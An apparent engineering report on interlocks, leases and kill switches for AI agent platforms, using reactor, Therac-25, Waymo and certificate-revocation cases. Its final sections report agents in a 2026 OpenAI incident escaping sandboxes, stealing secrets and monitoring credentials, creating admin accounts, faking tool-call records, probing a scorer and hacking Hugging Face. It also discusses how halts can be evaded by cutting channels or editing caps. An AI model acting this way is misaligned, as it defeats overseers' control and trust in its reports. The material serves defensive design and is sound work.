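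On 22 February 1983, during a startup at 20% power, the water level in the steam generators fell and the protection system sent a valid trip signal. Neither breaker opened, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analysis *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later, and nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed. Three days later, at 12% power, both breakers stuck again, and 25 seconds passed before the manual trip, or about 30 according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). The manual trip worked both times because the shunt coil did not depend on the sticking latch.

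The plant's owner discovered the first failure on 26 February, when questions from an NRC team prompted a closer look at the computer printout from the 22nd. By then the reactor had been restarted with two unreliable breakers.

The NRC's *Salem Restart Evaluation* (1983) attributes the failures mainly to excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. Dirt contributed, and operating the breakers more often than their designers intended may have too, which is a reason not to test mechanical parts too frequently. The plant had had no preventive maintenance programme for the breakers since they were installed. In January, after a breaker stuck on the neighbouring Salem 2 reactor, workers cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Salem 1 but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The work orders classified the job as unrelated to safety.

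Westinghouse, the manufacturer, had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974, after a breaker failed a test at another plant. Single breakers had since stuck at several reactors. The other breaker worked each time, so the reactor was still protected, but each failure was evidence of a fault that could affect both.

In its later analysis, the NRC treated the breakers' failures as far from independent. It normally gave the first breaker a 0.15% chance of failing, but it gave the second a 19% chance if the first had failed. It also assumed a 10% chance that the operators would not trip the reactor by hand. Given that both breakers had failed, it estimated the chance of core damage at about 1 in 430 for each event.

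Before the accident, the plant's safety analysis had not relied on the shunt coil, the device that ultimately shut the reactor down. Afterwards, according to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, the regulator required plants with reactors from Westinghouse and one other manufacturer to connect the coil to the automatic trip signal as well. It also required all plants to test each trip mechanism separately, because a joint test can pass when only one of them works.

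A broader US rule followed in 1984. It requires every pressurised water reactor to have equipment "diverse from the reactor trip system" that starts the emergency cooling water and stops the turbine if the reactor fails to trip (eCFR, the online federal regulations). NRC staff tied other changes to the reactor's type and manufacturer. At the Waterford 3 reactor in Louisiana, for example, LP&L planned a second shutdown system with a different design to rule out a failure common to both.

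### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold in the 1980s. It treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in position, the patient received an enormous overdose.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent radiation overdoses. AECL left most of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, some of it reused from older machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six known patients, at least three of whom died as a result.

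In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the best-known investigation of the accidents, which describes two separate software faults. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. Part of the program missed such corrections if the operator finished them within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and whenever it read zero, the software skipped its check on the turntable.

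The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. There it blew fuses but harmed nobody, because the machine's protective circuits did not depend on the software. AECL eventually agreed to give the Therac-25 hardware protection that could shut off the beam independently of the computer.

The case also shows that reliability calculations can mislead. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch, modified the machine and claimed that it was now at least 100,000 times safer. The calculation did not include the causes of the later accidents.

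A second computer running the same program would not have helped the patients in Tyler, because both computers would have missed the same correction. For a fault of this kind, β is effectively 100%. Having different people write the second program helps, but less than one might expect. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The versions were individually very reliable, but in a million tests they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

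### What interlocks on an AI platform share

On the example platform, the interlocks at different stages check different things, but the same few services keep them running.

| Shared part | How it can defeat several interlocks at once | One way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | The gateway cannot tell which agent is calling, and the duty officer cannot log in | An emergency login that works without the service |
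| Secrets store | One stolen administrator's key exposes the credentials of every monitor | Keep the key that signs halt orders elsewhere |
| Configuration system | One blank or mistaken file changes every limit | Interlocks reject implausible settings and keep the last good ones |
| Network | Alarms, halt orders and the agents' own traffic travel over one link | A second link, reserved for halts |
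| Deployment pipeline | One faulty update reaches every interlock | Update different interlocks on different days |
| On-call team | The person who receives all the alarms is asleep, or has learned to ignore them | A second person at another site, with a separate paging system |
| Model behind a monitor | The monitor overlooks the same things as the agent it watches | A fixed rule, or a check against the supplier's records |

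Google's outage of June 2025, which began with blank fields in one policy, is an example of the third row. An intruder can also get from one shared part to the next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got from a shared package server to tokens for the company's secrets store, its cloud identity service and the system that builds its software.

Separating everything would be expensive, and each extra system needs maintenance. Salem's owner did not properly maintain one kind of breaker mechanism, so a second kind would have needed better maintenance as well as better design. A small company should probably start by separating the interlocks on actions it can't undo. For the hospital supplier, a daily payment limit at the bank is a particularly good second protection because the bank runs it with different software, staff and logins, and it costs the supplier almost nothing. The limit would not stop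 an order that the supplier ships on credit.

### Models that make the same mistakes

If two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their misses are independent, together they will miss only 1%. If the second misses half of what the first misses, together they will miss 5%. Many AI safeguards now use one language model to check another, so it matters which figure is closer to the truth.

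*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when from different companies.

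Another 2025 study, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

Both studies tested models that are now old, mostly on questions with known answers. Spotting a dangerous tool call is a different task, and a monitor may see information that the agent does not. A company therefore can't use the results to predict how often its own monitor and agent will fail together, but they show that it is unsafe to multiply the two error rates as if the failures were independent. Buying the monitor from a different vendor only partly solves this problem.

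A company can directly measure how often its interlocks fail together. Suppose the hospital supplier stages 200 forbidden actions and shows each to both of its monitors. If each monitor misses 20 and their misses are independent, both should miss the same action about twice. If they miss 11 of the same actions, the second monitor adds much less protection than it seemed to. The supplier could then replace it with something that works differently, such as a fixed limit on quantity, and repeat the test with the same 200 actions.

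The staged actions should include the kinds of mistake the agent makes. A monitor built on the ordering agent's model might accept a forecast of two million gloves for the same reason the agent did. A program that compares the order with last year's consumption doesn't have this weakness, but it would miss a theft disguised as a normal-sized order.

### Finding single points of failure

The supplier can find most of its shared dependencies with a diagram and then confirm them with deliberate faults.

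1. For each interlock, list everything it needs in order to sense a problem, decide what to do and stop the work. Include people, telephones and the source of its software updates. Then list what each of those needs, and continue until the list reaches things that the company does not control.
2. Join the lists into one diagram and remove one item at a time. For each removal, note which interlocks would still stop a dangerous order.
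3. Repeat the exercise on the assumption that the item works but gives wrong answers. An identity service that accepts a forged login can be more dangerous than one that is down.
4. Cause the most serious of these faults on purpose, first on a copy of the platform and then on a small part of the live one.
5. Fix what fails, and repeat the process whenever somebody changes a shared part.

Duplicating only part of the path may achieve little, so the first step has to cover all of it. Lundteigen works through a safety system with three sensors, one controller and two valves. The controller is by far the most reliable component, but it has no duplicate, and it contributes nearly 60% of the system's chance of failure before common causes are counted. Similarly, if three monitors can stop the ordering agent only through one gateway, the gateway may affect the chance of failure more than a fourth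 monitor would.

The second step might give the following table for an order of two million gloves. In this version of the platform, the interlocks let work through when they cannot read their settings, and halt orders reach the gateway through the configuration system.

| What the supplier removes | Limit on implausible forecasts | Spending cap at the gateway | Duty officer's halt | Bank's payment limit |
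|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration system | Lost | Lost | Lost | Works |
| Identity service | Works | Lost | Lost | Works |
| Gateway | Works | Lost | Lost | Works |
| Duty officer | Works | Works | Lost | Works |

The configuration system is a single point of failure for all three of the company's own protections, although they belong to different stages and probably different teams. Giving halt orders a separate channel would fix this for one protection, and storing the last good limits on the machines that enforce them would fix it for the other two.

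The fourth step matters because a diagram shows only what the people who drew it know about. An engineer might make the configuration system return a blank file to one test agent, then have that agent try to place a large order. Other tests could cut off the agent's monitor, make the identity service refuse every login, or page the duty officer without warning. The supplier should agree beforehand to reject the test orders, in case every protection fails.

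Each test should isolate one protection. If the bank blocks the payment, the engineer may conclude that the spending cap works when it does not, much as the manual trip at Salem hid the failed breakers on 22 February. The engineer should record which protection stopped the order in each test, and check the same thing after every real halt.

*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026) describes a prototype emergency stop for autonomous vehicles with this kind of testing built in. Its two processors have different architectures and memory layouts. Both read the stop button, and each checks the other's state. Engineers can inject faults through a separate interface to confirm that every diagnostic check responds. Wen and Tan gave the design 80 points on a common-cause checklist, which requires at least 65. But both processors are on one chip, so the design is less diverse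 than two separate devices would be, and damage to the chip could affect both.

### When the failures are not random

These formulas all assume random failures at a steady rate, but an adversary will attack the weakest shared part. If one password can switch off both the spending cap and the gateway's halt check, the chance that both fail is close to 100% once an adversary has stolen it, even if they would seldom break down in the same month by chance.

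The voting arrangement also determines which attack is easier. If either of two monitors can halt the ordering agent, an intruder must defeat both to keep it running but needs to fool only one to stop the hospitals' deliveries. If both monitors must agree to halt it, defeating one is enough to keep the agent running, while stopping deliveries requires fooling both. With two-out-of-three voting, the intruder must defeat two monitors for either attack, provided no single credential controls more than one of them.

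For deliberate attacks, the dependency diagram is therefore more useful than the probabilities. For each shared part, the supplier can ask what an intruder would need in order to control it, and which interlocks would still work. OpenAI recommends that companies also have their own AI agents attack their production controls continuously, because several harmless-looking changes over days or weeks can together create a gap in those controls. Such an attack on the example platform might reveal that an agent can edit the configuration file containing its own spending cap. Monthly tests for random faults would not show this, because the cap would pass every test until the agent changed it.

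## What should happen when the halt signal is lost?

A monthly test can show that a halt order reaches the gateway that day, but the network may be down in an emergency. Engineers therefore have to decide what each part of the platform does when it receives nothing from the control plane. If the parts keep running, anyone who cuts the channel disables the kill switch, but if they stop, every fault in the channel causes an outage.

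The best argument for keeping the platform running when the signal is lost is that most losses have harmless causes. If the channel failed ten times a year for five minutes each time, an emergency at a random moment would have about a 1 in 10,500 chance of falling within one of those gaps. A platform that stopped whenever the channel failed would interrupt the hospitals' deliveries ten times a year to guard against that coincidence.

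The best argument for stopping is that the problem that calls for a halt may also have caused the signal loss. An intruder who wants the ordering agent to keep running will cut the channel first, and so might an agent that is trying to avoid a halt. A runaway agent could also accidentally block the halt order by flooding the network with traffic.

### Permission that runs out

Railways have long designed brakes to stop the train when the control signal is lost. A train driver has to keep a dead man's handle pressed, and letting go applies the brakes. Early air brakes needed pressure from the locomotive to apply them, so a burst hose left the train without brakes. George Westinghouse's automatic brake of the 1870s reversed this by using pressure in a pipe along the train to keep the brakes off. When that pressure drops, each carriage applies its brakes with compressed air from its own tank,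 so both halves stop if the train breaks in two.

A driver who collapses may fall on the handle and hold it down. Relying on an agent's own reports to decide whether it keeps running has the same problem. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting what agents are doing, warns that a hung or compromised agent may keep sending normal reports. Permission to continue should therefore come from outside the agent.

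A lease works this way. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent, and the chip licences that CNAS proposed are leases too. For the ordering agent, a lease might work as follows:

1. The agent asks a renewal service for permission to run. The service checks the list of halts and returns a signed lease that expires in 60 seconds.
2. The agent presents the lease with every order, and the gateway checks the signature and the time.
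3. Every 20 seconds, the agent asks for a new lease.
4. To halt the agent, the service refuses to renew. A crash or a cut cable has the same effect, because no renewal arrives.
5. When the lease runs out, the gateway rejects the agent's orders.

The gateway has to enforce the expiry because the agent could ignore its own clock. Even an honest agent could send an order too late if its machine froze for two minutes just before sending it, then resumed without rechecking the time. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, therefore requires a check at the moment of execution and a new decision if the permission has expired.

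With these numbers, a worker that loses contact stops within 60 seconds. The worst time for the renewal service to fail is just before a renewal is due, when 40 seconds of the lease remain. A worker can therefore keep running through any outage shorter than about 40 seconds, if it retries every second or so after a failed attempt. If it waited the full 20 seconds between attempts, an outage of just over 20 seconds could stop it.

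| Lease | Renewed every | Longest run after a refusal | Outage it is sure to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | About 40 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 20 minutes | 1 hour | About 40 minutes |

A fast agent can perform many operations in any of these periods. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated an agent that performed 100 operations per time step. With a lease of 60 steps, it carried out 6,000 unauthorised operations after the refusal. When each credential also expired after 50 operations, the agent carried out only 50, and a faster agent would have carried out no more.

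The ordering agent could have a similar limit. At two orders a minute, a 15-minute lease would allow 30 more orders after a refusal, but a lease that also ended after five orders would allow at most five. One of the five could still be for two million gloves, so the agent needs its spending cap as well. Parakhin's limit applies to each credential separately, so a child agent's orders should count toward its parent's five.

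### A pushed order and a lease together

A halt order that the operator pushes to the gateway takes effect almost immediately if the channel works. Letting a lease expire takes longer but works even if no message gets through. A platform can use both.

| Design | Halt, channel working | Halt, channel cut | Five-minute outage with no emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed order only | About a second | Never takes effect | Work continues |
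| 60-second lease only | Up to 60 seconds | Up to 60 seconds | Work stops |
| 15-minute lease only | Up to 15 minutes | Up to 15 minutes | Work continues |
| Pushed order and 60-second lease | About a second | Up to 60 seconds | Work stops |
| Pushed order and 15-minute lease | About a second | Up to 15 minutes | Work continues |

If the company normally halts the agent with a pushed order, the lease matters only when the push fails, so the company can set a longer lease than it could otherwise. But no sensible lease would have outlasted OpenAI's four-hour control-plane outage of December 2024. And although an intruder can't keep the agent running by cutting the channel, they can still stop the hospitals' deliveries that way. Work that must not stop needs a substitute, because a longer lease only delays the stoppage.

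### The precedent of web certificates

Browser makers faced the same choice on a far larger scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by an organisation known as a certificate authority. If a thief steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects people only if their browsers receive the revocation. Browsers used to query the authority when they connected to a site. If they got no response, they accepted the certificate anyway.

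ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post announcing a change to Chrome, explains why browsers don't require an answer when they check whether a certificate has been revoked. A public Wi-Fi network often blocks every address except its login page, including the certificate authority's, so a browser that required an answer could not open the login page. The authority's server would also become a single point of failure for every site that relied on it. But the post compares checks that can go unanswered to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because an attacker who can impersonate a site can usually block the check as well.

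Some people thought browsers should have required an answer to every revocation check. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* recommends a Firefox setting that does this, and reports that its writers had used it since it first appeared without any problems. Their experience suggests that failing closed can suit people who choose it and have reliable connections, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen if every traveller's browser did the same.

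Chrome pushed a list of important certificate revocations to browsers through its update system. An attacker could still block the updates, but would have to block them continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than just blocking a live check during the attack. An AI platform gets the same benefit if each gateway keeps its own copy of the halt list.

Another answer was to make certificates expire sooner. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, has offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours. One reason, McPherrin (2026) writes in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, is that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key could otherwise remain useful for up to 90 days. When ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, announced the short certificates, it said they would not include an address for checking revocation.

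Let's Encrypt keeps its six-day certificates optional because some website owners still don't renew automatically. Its default lifetime is 90 days, but according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the maximum will fall to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect in March 2029. A company that gives its agents short leases will likewise need to automate renewal.

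Six days would be far too long for an agent's credential. Agents commonly use access tokens that last 15 to 60 minutes, according to Deochake's *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (2026), and even that is long enough for a child agent to do damage after its parent has stopped. In Deochake's design, a parent agent issues a signed "heartbeat" every ten seconds, and a child must present a recent one whenever it logs in. The service needs only the parent's public key and a clock to check the heartbeat, so the check works without a network connection to a central authority.

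If the operator stops the parent, all its descendants lose access within 40 seconds, compared with up to an hour for an ordinary token. In a test with 49 agents in four generations, all of them lost access within the predicted time. However, an intruder who steals the parent's signing key can forge heartbeats, and the service can't distinguish a broken network from a deliberate stop. Outside companies would also have to adopt the scheme. Until they do, the hospital supplier can keep suppliers' passwords inside its gateway and give the agents only leases on the gateway.

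An expired lease should only suspend the agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends combining short-lived, narrow permissions with a permanent identity record, which also makes the agent easier to restart.

### Stopping a chatbot, a training run or a payment

A lease determines when work stops. Engineers still have to define the safe state, which differs greatly from one kind of work to another.

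A chatbot is the easiest case, because stopping it mid-sentence seldom hurts anyone. If people use it for urgent problems, it should show a phone number for human help.

A training run that stops suddenly can restart from its last checkpoint. If it saves one every 30 minutes, it loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 2,500 chip-hours on 10,000 chips. A controlled stop loses almost nothing because the run can save a new checkpoint first. But if the operator halted the run because the model was behaving strangely, that checkpoint contains the strange behaviour too. The platform should keep several older checkpoints and prevent anyone from loading the latest one until somebody has examined it.

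An agent halfway through a payment is harder. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far the operation has progressed. For a deposit on the gloves, the possibilities are:

| When the lease runs out | Safe response |
|---|---|
| Before the gateway sends the payment | Discard it and release the money reserved for it |
| After sending, before the bank answers | Record the outcome as unknown and ask the bank |
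| After the bank confirms, before the agent books delivery | Ask for a refund, or have staff book the delivery |
| After delivery | Let staff decide whether to return the gloves |

The unknown outcome in the second row causes the most trouble. If the gateway assumes the payment failed and sends another, the company may pay twice. An idempotency key, a unique number attached to the payment, prevents this because the bank carries out only one payment with that number, however many times it receives the request. Until the bank answers, the platform should keep a record of the request and the permission behind it, and count the money as spent.

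A refund is a compensating action, a new step that offsets an earlier one. Engineers call a series of steps a "saga" if each step has a compensating action ready. On the example platform, a small separate program could hold a credential that lets it cancel orders and request refunds but not buy anything. The program would still work after the operator had revoked the ordering agent's access. No compensating action can retrieve a patient's name once an agent has sent it to a supplier, so sending such information should require a live check.

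The gateway can also avoid half-finished payments. If a payment takes up to ten seconds, the gateway should not start one when the lease has less than ten seconds left.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Stopping a vehicle in traffic can be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed, and they wait until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the blackout caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that the delays contributed to congestion.

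In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended its ride service and sped up efforts to park its cars or return them to the depot. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

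The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That is more cars than Waymo had in the area, so the authority probably reported the number of stops as the number of cars. The two accounts agree better on how often people had to retrieve a car. The authority counts at least 63 such cases, which is just under 4% of 1,593.

Waymo argues that the total exaggerates its effect on traffic because it includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers. That is plausible, but at a city hearing in March 2026 the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. The authority says at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

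The emergency hotline was overloaded too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called it 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes for an answer. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in the cars' requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the people trying to move the cars lost help for the same reason the cars did.

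Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waiting for an answer is reasonable for one uncertain car at a junction, but it works badly when hundreds of cars become uncertain together and share the same remote staff. A company should test its default with the whole fleet cut off at once, as well as with a single vehicle.

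Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there rely less on remote assistance. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Waymo's Chinmay Jain as saying that cars notified of a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." This should help, given that Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the December outage. But the notice still has to reach the cars, and a blackout could also disrupt the mobile network. A car that receives neither the notice nor a reply from remote assistance needs a plan it can carry out alone, such as moving out of the traffic lane and parking.

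### Choosing a default for each stage

The Waymo case suggests that there are options besides carrying on and stopping. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for responding to dangerous AI models, recommends preparing fallbacks for customers in advance. When a developer withdraws a model, safety-critical customers could then move to a less capable system or to human operators.

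For each kind of work, the hospital supplier could ask whether continuing without supervision could do serious harm, and whether stopping would. If continuing could not do serious harm, the work can continue. If continuing could do serious harm but stopping would not, the work should stop. If both would do serious harm, a simpler system should take over.

The lease should last no longer than the company could tolerate the worker's worst behaviour. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) also sets lease lengths by risk. In its example, an agent may hold read permission for 60 minutes but write permission for only 20. The lengths below are illustrative, and most of the defaults are the same as for a broken interlock.

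| Work | Lease | When the lease runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Data ingestion | 1 hour | New files wait in quarantine |
| Training | 15 minutes | The run saves a checkpoint and pauses |
| Tests of hacking ability | 60 seconds | The run pauses and the sandbox stays sealed |
| Release | None; every release needs a live check | The previous version stays in service |
| Forecasts for internal reports | 1 hour | Forecasts continue with a warning |
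| Orders and payments | 60 seconds or five orders | The agent may read but not buy; staff place urgent orders |
| Blood deliveries | 15 minutes | A fixed timetable takes over, with staff on call |

Tests of hacking ability have one of the shortest leases because the agents in them may be able to cut the channel. The blood deliveries have a longer lease because a handover is itself risky, and a brief network fault should not trigger one. The fixed timetable must not depend on anything that the halt might cover. If it used last night's forecasts from version 7, it would repeat the mistake that led to the halt.

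### Restarting

A worker that stopped because of a network fault can usually restart by itself when renewals resume, since nobody decided to stop it. A worker under a halt order must stay stopped until a person clears the latch. Both workers may lose contact during the same outage, so each must fetch the current list of halts before it does anything else. Otherwise an intruder could cut the channel, wait for the operator to issue a halt, and then restart the worker by restoring the channel.

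Someone from outside the waiting team should clear the latch, and only on evidence that the old work has ended. Empty queues aren't enough evidence, because Zhu and Wang show that two systems can each correctly report having no work left while a message is travelling between them. They address this by matching every message sent with a record that the receiver accepted or rejected it.

For the glove order, someone would have to telephone any supplier whose systems can't provide such a record. If doubt remains, the approver could release the agents that don't deal with that supplier and keep the rest stopped. Evidence that the old orders are no longer active doesn't show that the model is fixed. O'Brien and colleagues recommend testing a repaired model before restoring service, possibly with outside experts to certify the results. One of the strongest measures on their list is a ban on redeployment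 until an independent review approves it. For a forecasting model, a test against suppliers' invoices would probably be enough.

Restarting everything at once can cause a new outage, as Google found in June 2025. Suppose a large platform has 6,000 workers, and each must load its settings from a database that can serve 20 workers a second. If they all start together, most of the requests time out, the workers try again, and the retries keep the database overloaded. If each worker waits a random time of up to ten minutes, about ten start every second and the database can keep up. A worker should retry quickly only while its lease is still running, because quick retries bring little benefit after the lease expires.

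The order of the restart matters too. The hospital supplier could restart blood deliveries first, then the read-only agents, then one ordering agent with a low spending cap. The others could follow after a few hours of normal orders. Waymo used a similar staged approach to stop its cars, returning them to their depots in waves.

After a four-hour stop, the queue may contain orders that staff have already placed by telephone, and a returning agent could buy the same gloves a second time. Before anyone releases a waiting order, the gateway should compare it with current stock and with the orders placed during the halt. It should also switch off each route's fixed timetable as the delivery agent takes that route back, so that two lorries don't arrive for the same blood.

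## How long does it take from first warning to full stop?

A 60-second lease limits how long the ordering agent can go on buying after somebody refuses to renew it. It does nothing about the hours that may pass before anybody makes that decision. The time from first warning to full stop has four parts:

- Detection runs from the first sign of trouble until an alert reaches a person or program that can act on it.
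- Decision runs from the alert until somebody orders a halt.
- Delivery runs from the order until the enforcement points carry it out.
- Confirmation runs until somebody has checked that nothing within the scope of the halt is still working.

Suppose a platform runs 500 agents that each take two actions a second. Most of these actions may be harmless, but any of them could cause harm. If detecting a problem takes ten minutes, deciding whether to halt takes 30 minutes and delivering the halt command takes one minute, the agents take about 2.5 million actions before they stop, 1.8 million of them while people decide. Cutting delivery from a minute to a second would prevent only 59,000 actions, or about 2%.

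Slow confirmation that every agent has stopped can be almost as bad. If the halt misses five of the 500 agents and they run for another day, those five take 864,000 actions between them.

### The Hugging Face incident, from May to July 2026

OpenAI has published many of the incident's times to the minute, so the incident is an unusually good test case for tracing and halting. About nine weeks passed between the first sign that a team noticed and the shutdown of the last checkpoint.

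| Date in 2026 | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | A link from that team's observations to the people who handle incidents |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that a stop is not required | A rule on when to stop, and someone with clear authority to apply it |
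| 4–7 July | The package server fails; responders find that an intruder has administrator access, rebuild the server and let evaluations restart | A link between this incident and the records from May and June |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet, and from 11 July they break into Hugging Face | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning on these runs |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion; OpenAI contacts it as a customer | A link between the two companies' records |
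| 19 July | An alert arrives; responders begin stopping runs five and a half hours later | A quick way to get from the alert to the run, and authority to pause it meanwhile |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation and connects its agents to the intrusion | An inventory of the accounts that agents had created |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the responsible model's family has stopped, and lock up the weights | An independent check of that report |
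| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference with the responsible model and the models derived from it | An inventory that included derived models |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more checkpoint | A complete inventory of checkpoints |

OpenAI has acknowledged most of the gaps up to 13 July. The later ones are inferences from its timeline.

Several groups of staff each knew part of what had happened. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board and which evaluation it belonged to, but the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not see its significance. If the June responders had filed a record under the package server's name, anyone investigating that server in July could have found it. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signs should have triggered an earlier response.

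The July repair closed the route that responders knew about, but the agents soon found another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the runs that followed. The earliest they examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by OpenAI's timeline, agents were on the internet three hours later.

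Participation then spread fast. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. When an agent first extracted data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, about 20% of the board's agents were taking part in the attack, and by that afternoon the vast majority were. In all, about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. A halt in the first hour would have involved stopping far fewer agents than one in the twelfth.

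Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to SecurityBrief UK, a technology news site, Hugging Face's detection system uses language models to sort security signals, and correlating those signals revealed the break-in. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, two to three days after the first data leaked. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after the leak and concerned its own package server.

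Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The companies connected their investigations three days later. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that its agents used for storage. Hugging Face had seen the same account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. If the companies had exchanged those two identifiers on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner.

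The decision on 19 July was also slow. The alert arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37. In between, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 secrets from a company credential store, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Three minutes before the stops began, an agent completed its evaluation task. Staff probably spent part of the delay investigating, since the alert described unusual activity on the package server and they had to trace it to ExploitGym. A trace identifier on each request to the server would have shortened that work.

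After that alert, confirming that everything had stopped took the longest. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. On 23 July, staff reported that all work with the model family had stopped, but OpenAI's account gives 25 July as the date training and inference stopped. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. The later date may refer to derived models that the earlier report left out, or the earlier report may have been wrong. A checkpoint found on 29 July shows the earlier report was at least incomplete.

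### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. Their findings broadly agree with OpenAI's account of what the agents did: the same two models took part, many agents began cheating because their tasks were impossible, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked on 11 July.

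The investigators did not check OpenAI's response because the terms of the investigation excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The times of OpenAI's alerts and shutdowns therefore come from the company's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it.

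The two accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI's technical report emphasises the search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had answers and thought the scorer would also check their methods. OpenAI's shorter summary gives a similar explanation. The difference matters for detection because a monitor that looked only for stolen answers might miss an agent studying the scorer.

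A more important difference concerns the records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that had run. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither report settles this. All the fakes found were small tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

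They also found that at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the board's agents stopped at once, and nobody has explained why. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed them. OpenAI's list of key events doesn't mention the halt, and neither account suggests that anyone was trying to stop the attack. The halt slowed the agents more than anything OpenAI is known to have done that week, but on 13 July some of the remaining agents downloaded Hugging Face's source code.

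The transcripts had no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. OpenAI's records fell short of a basic standard, since an ordinary trace records when every operation starts and ends.

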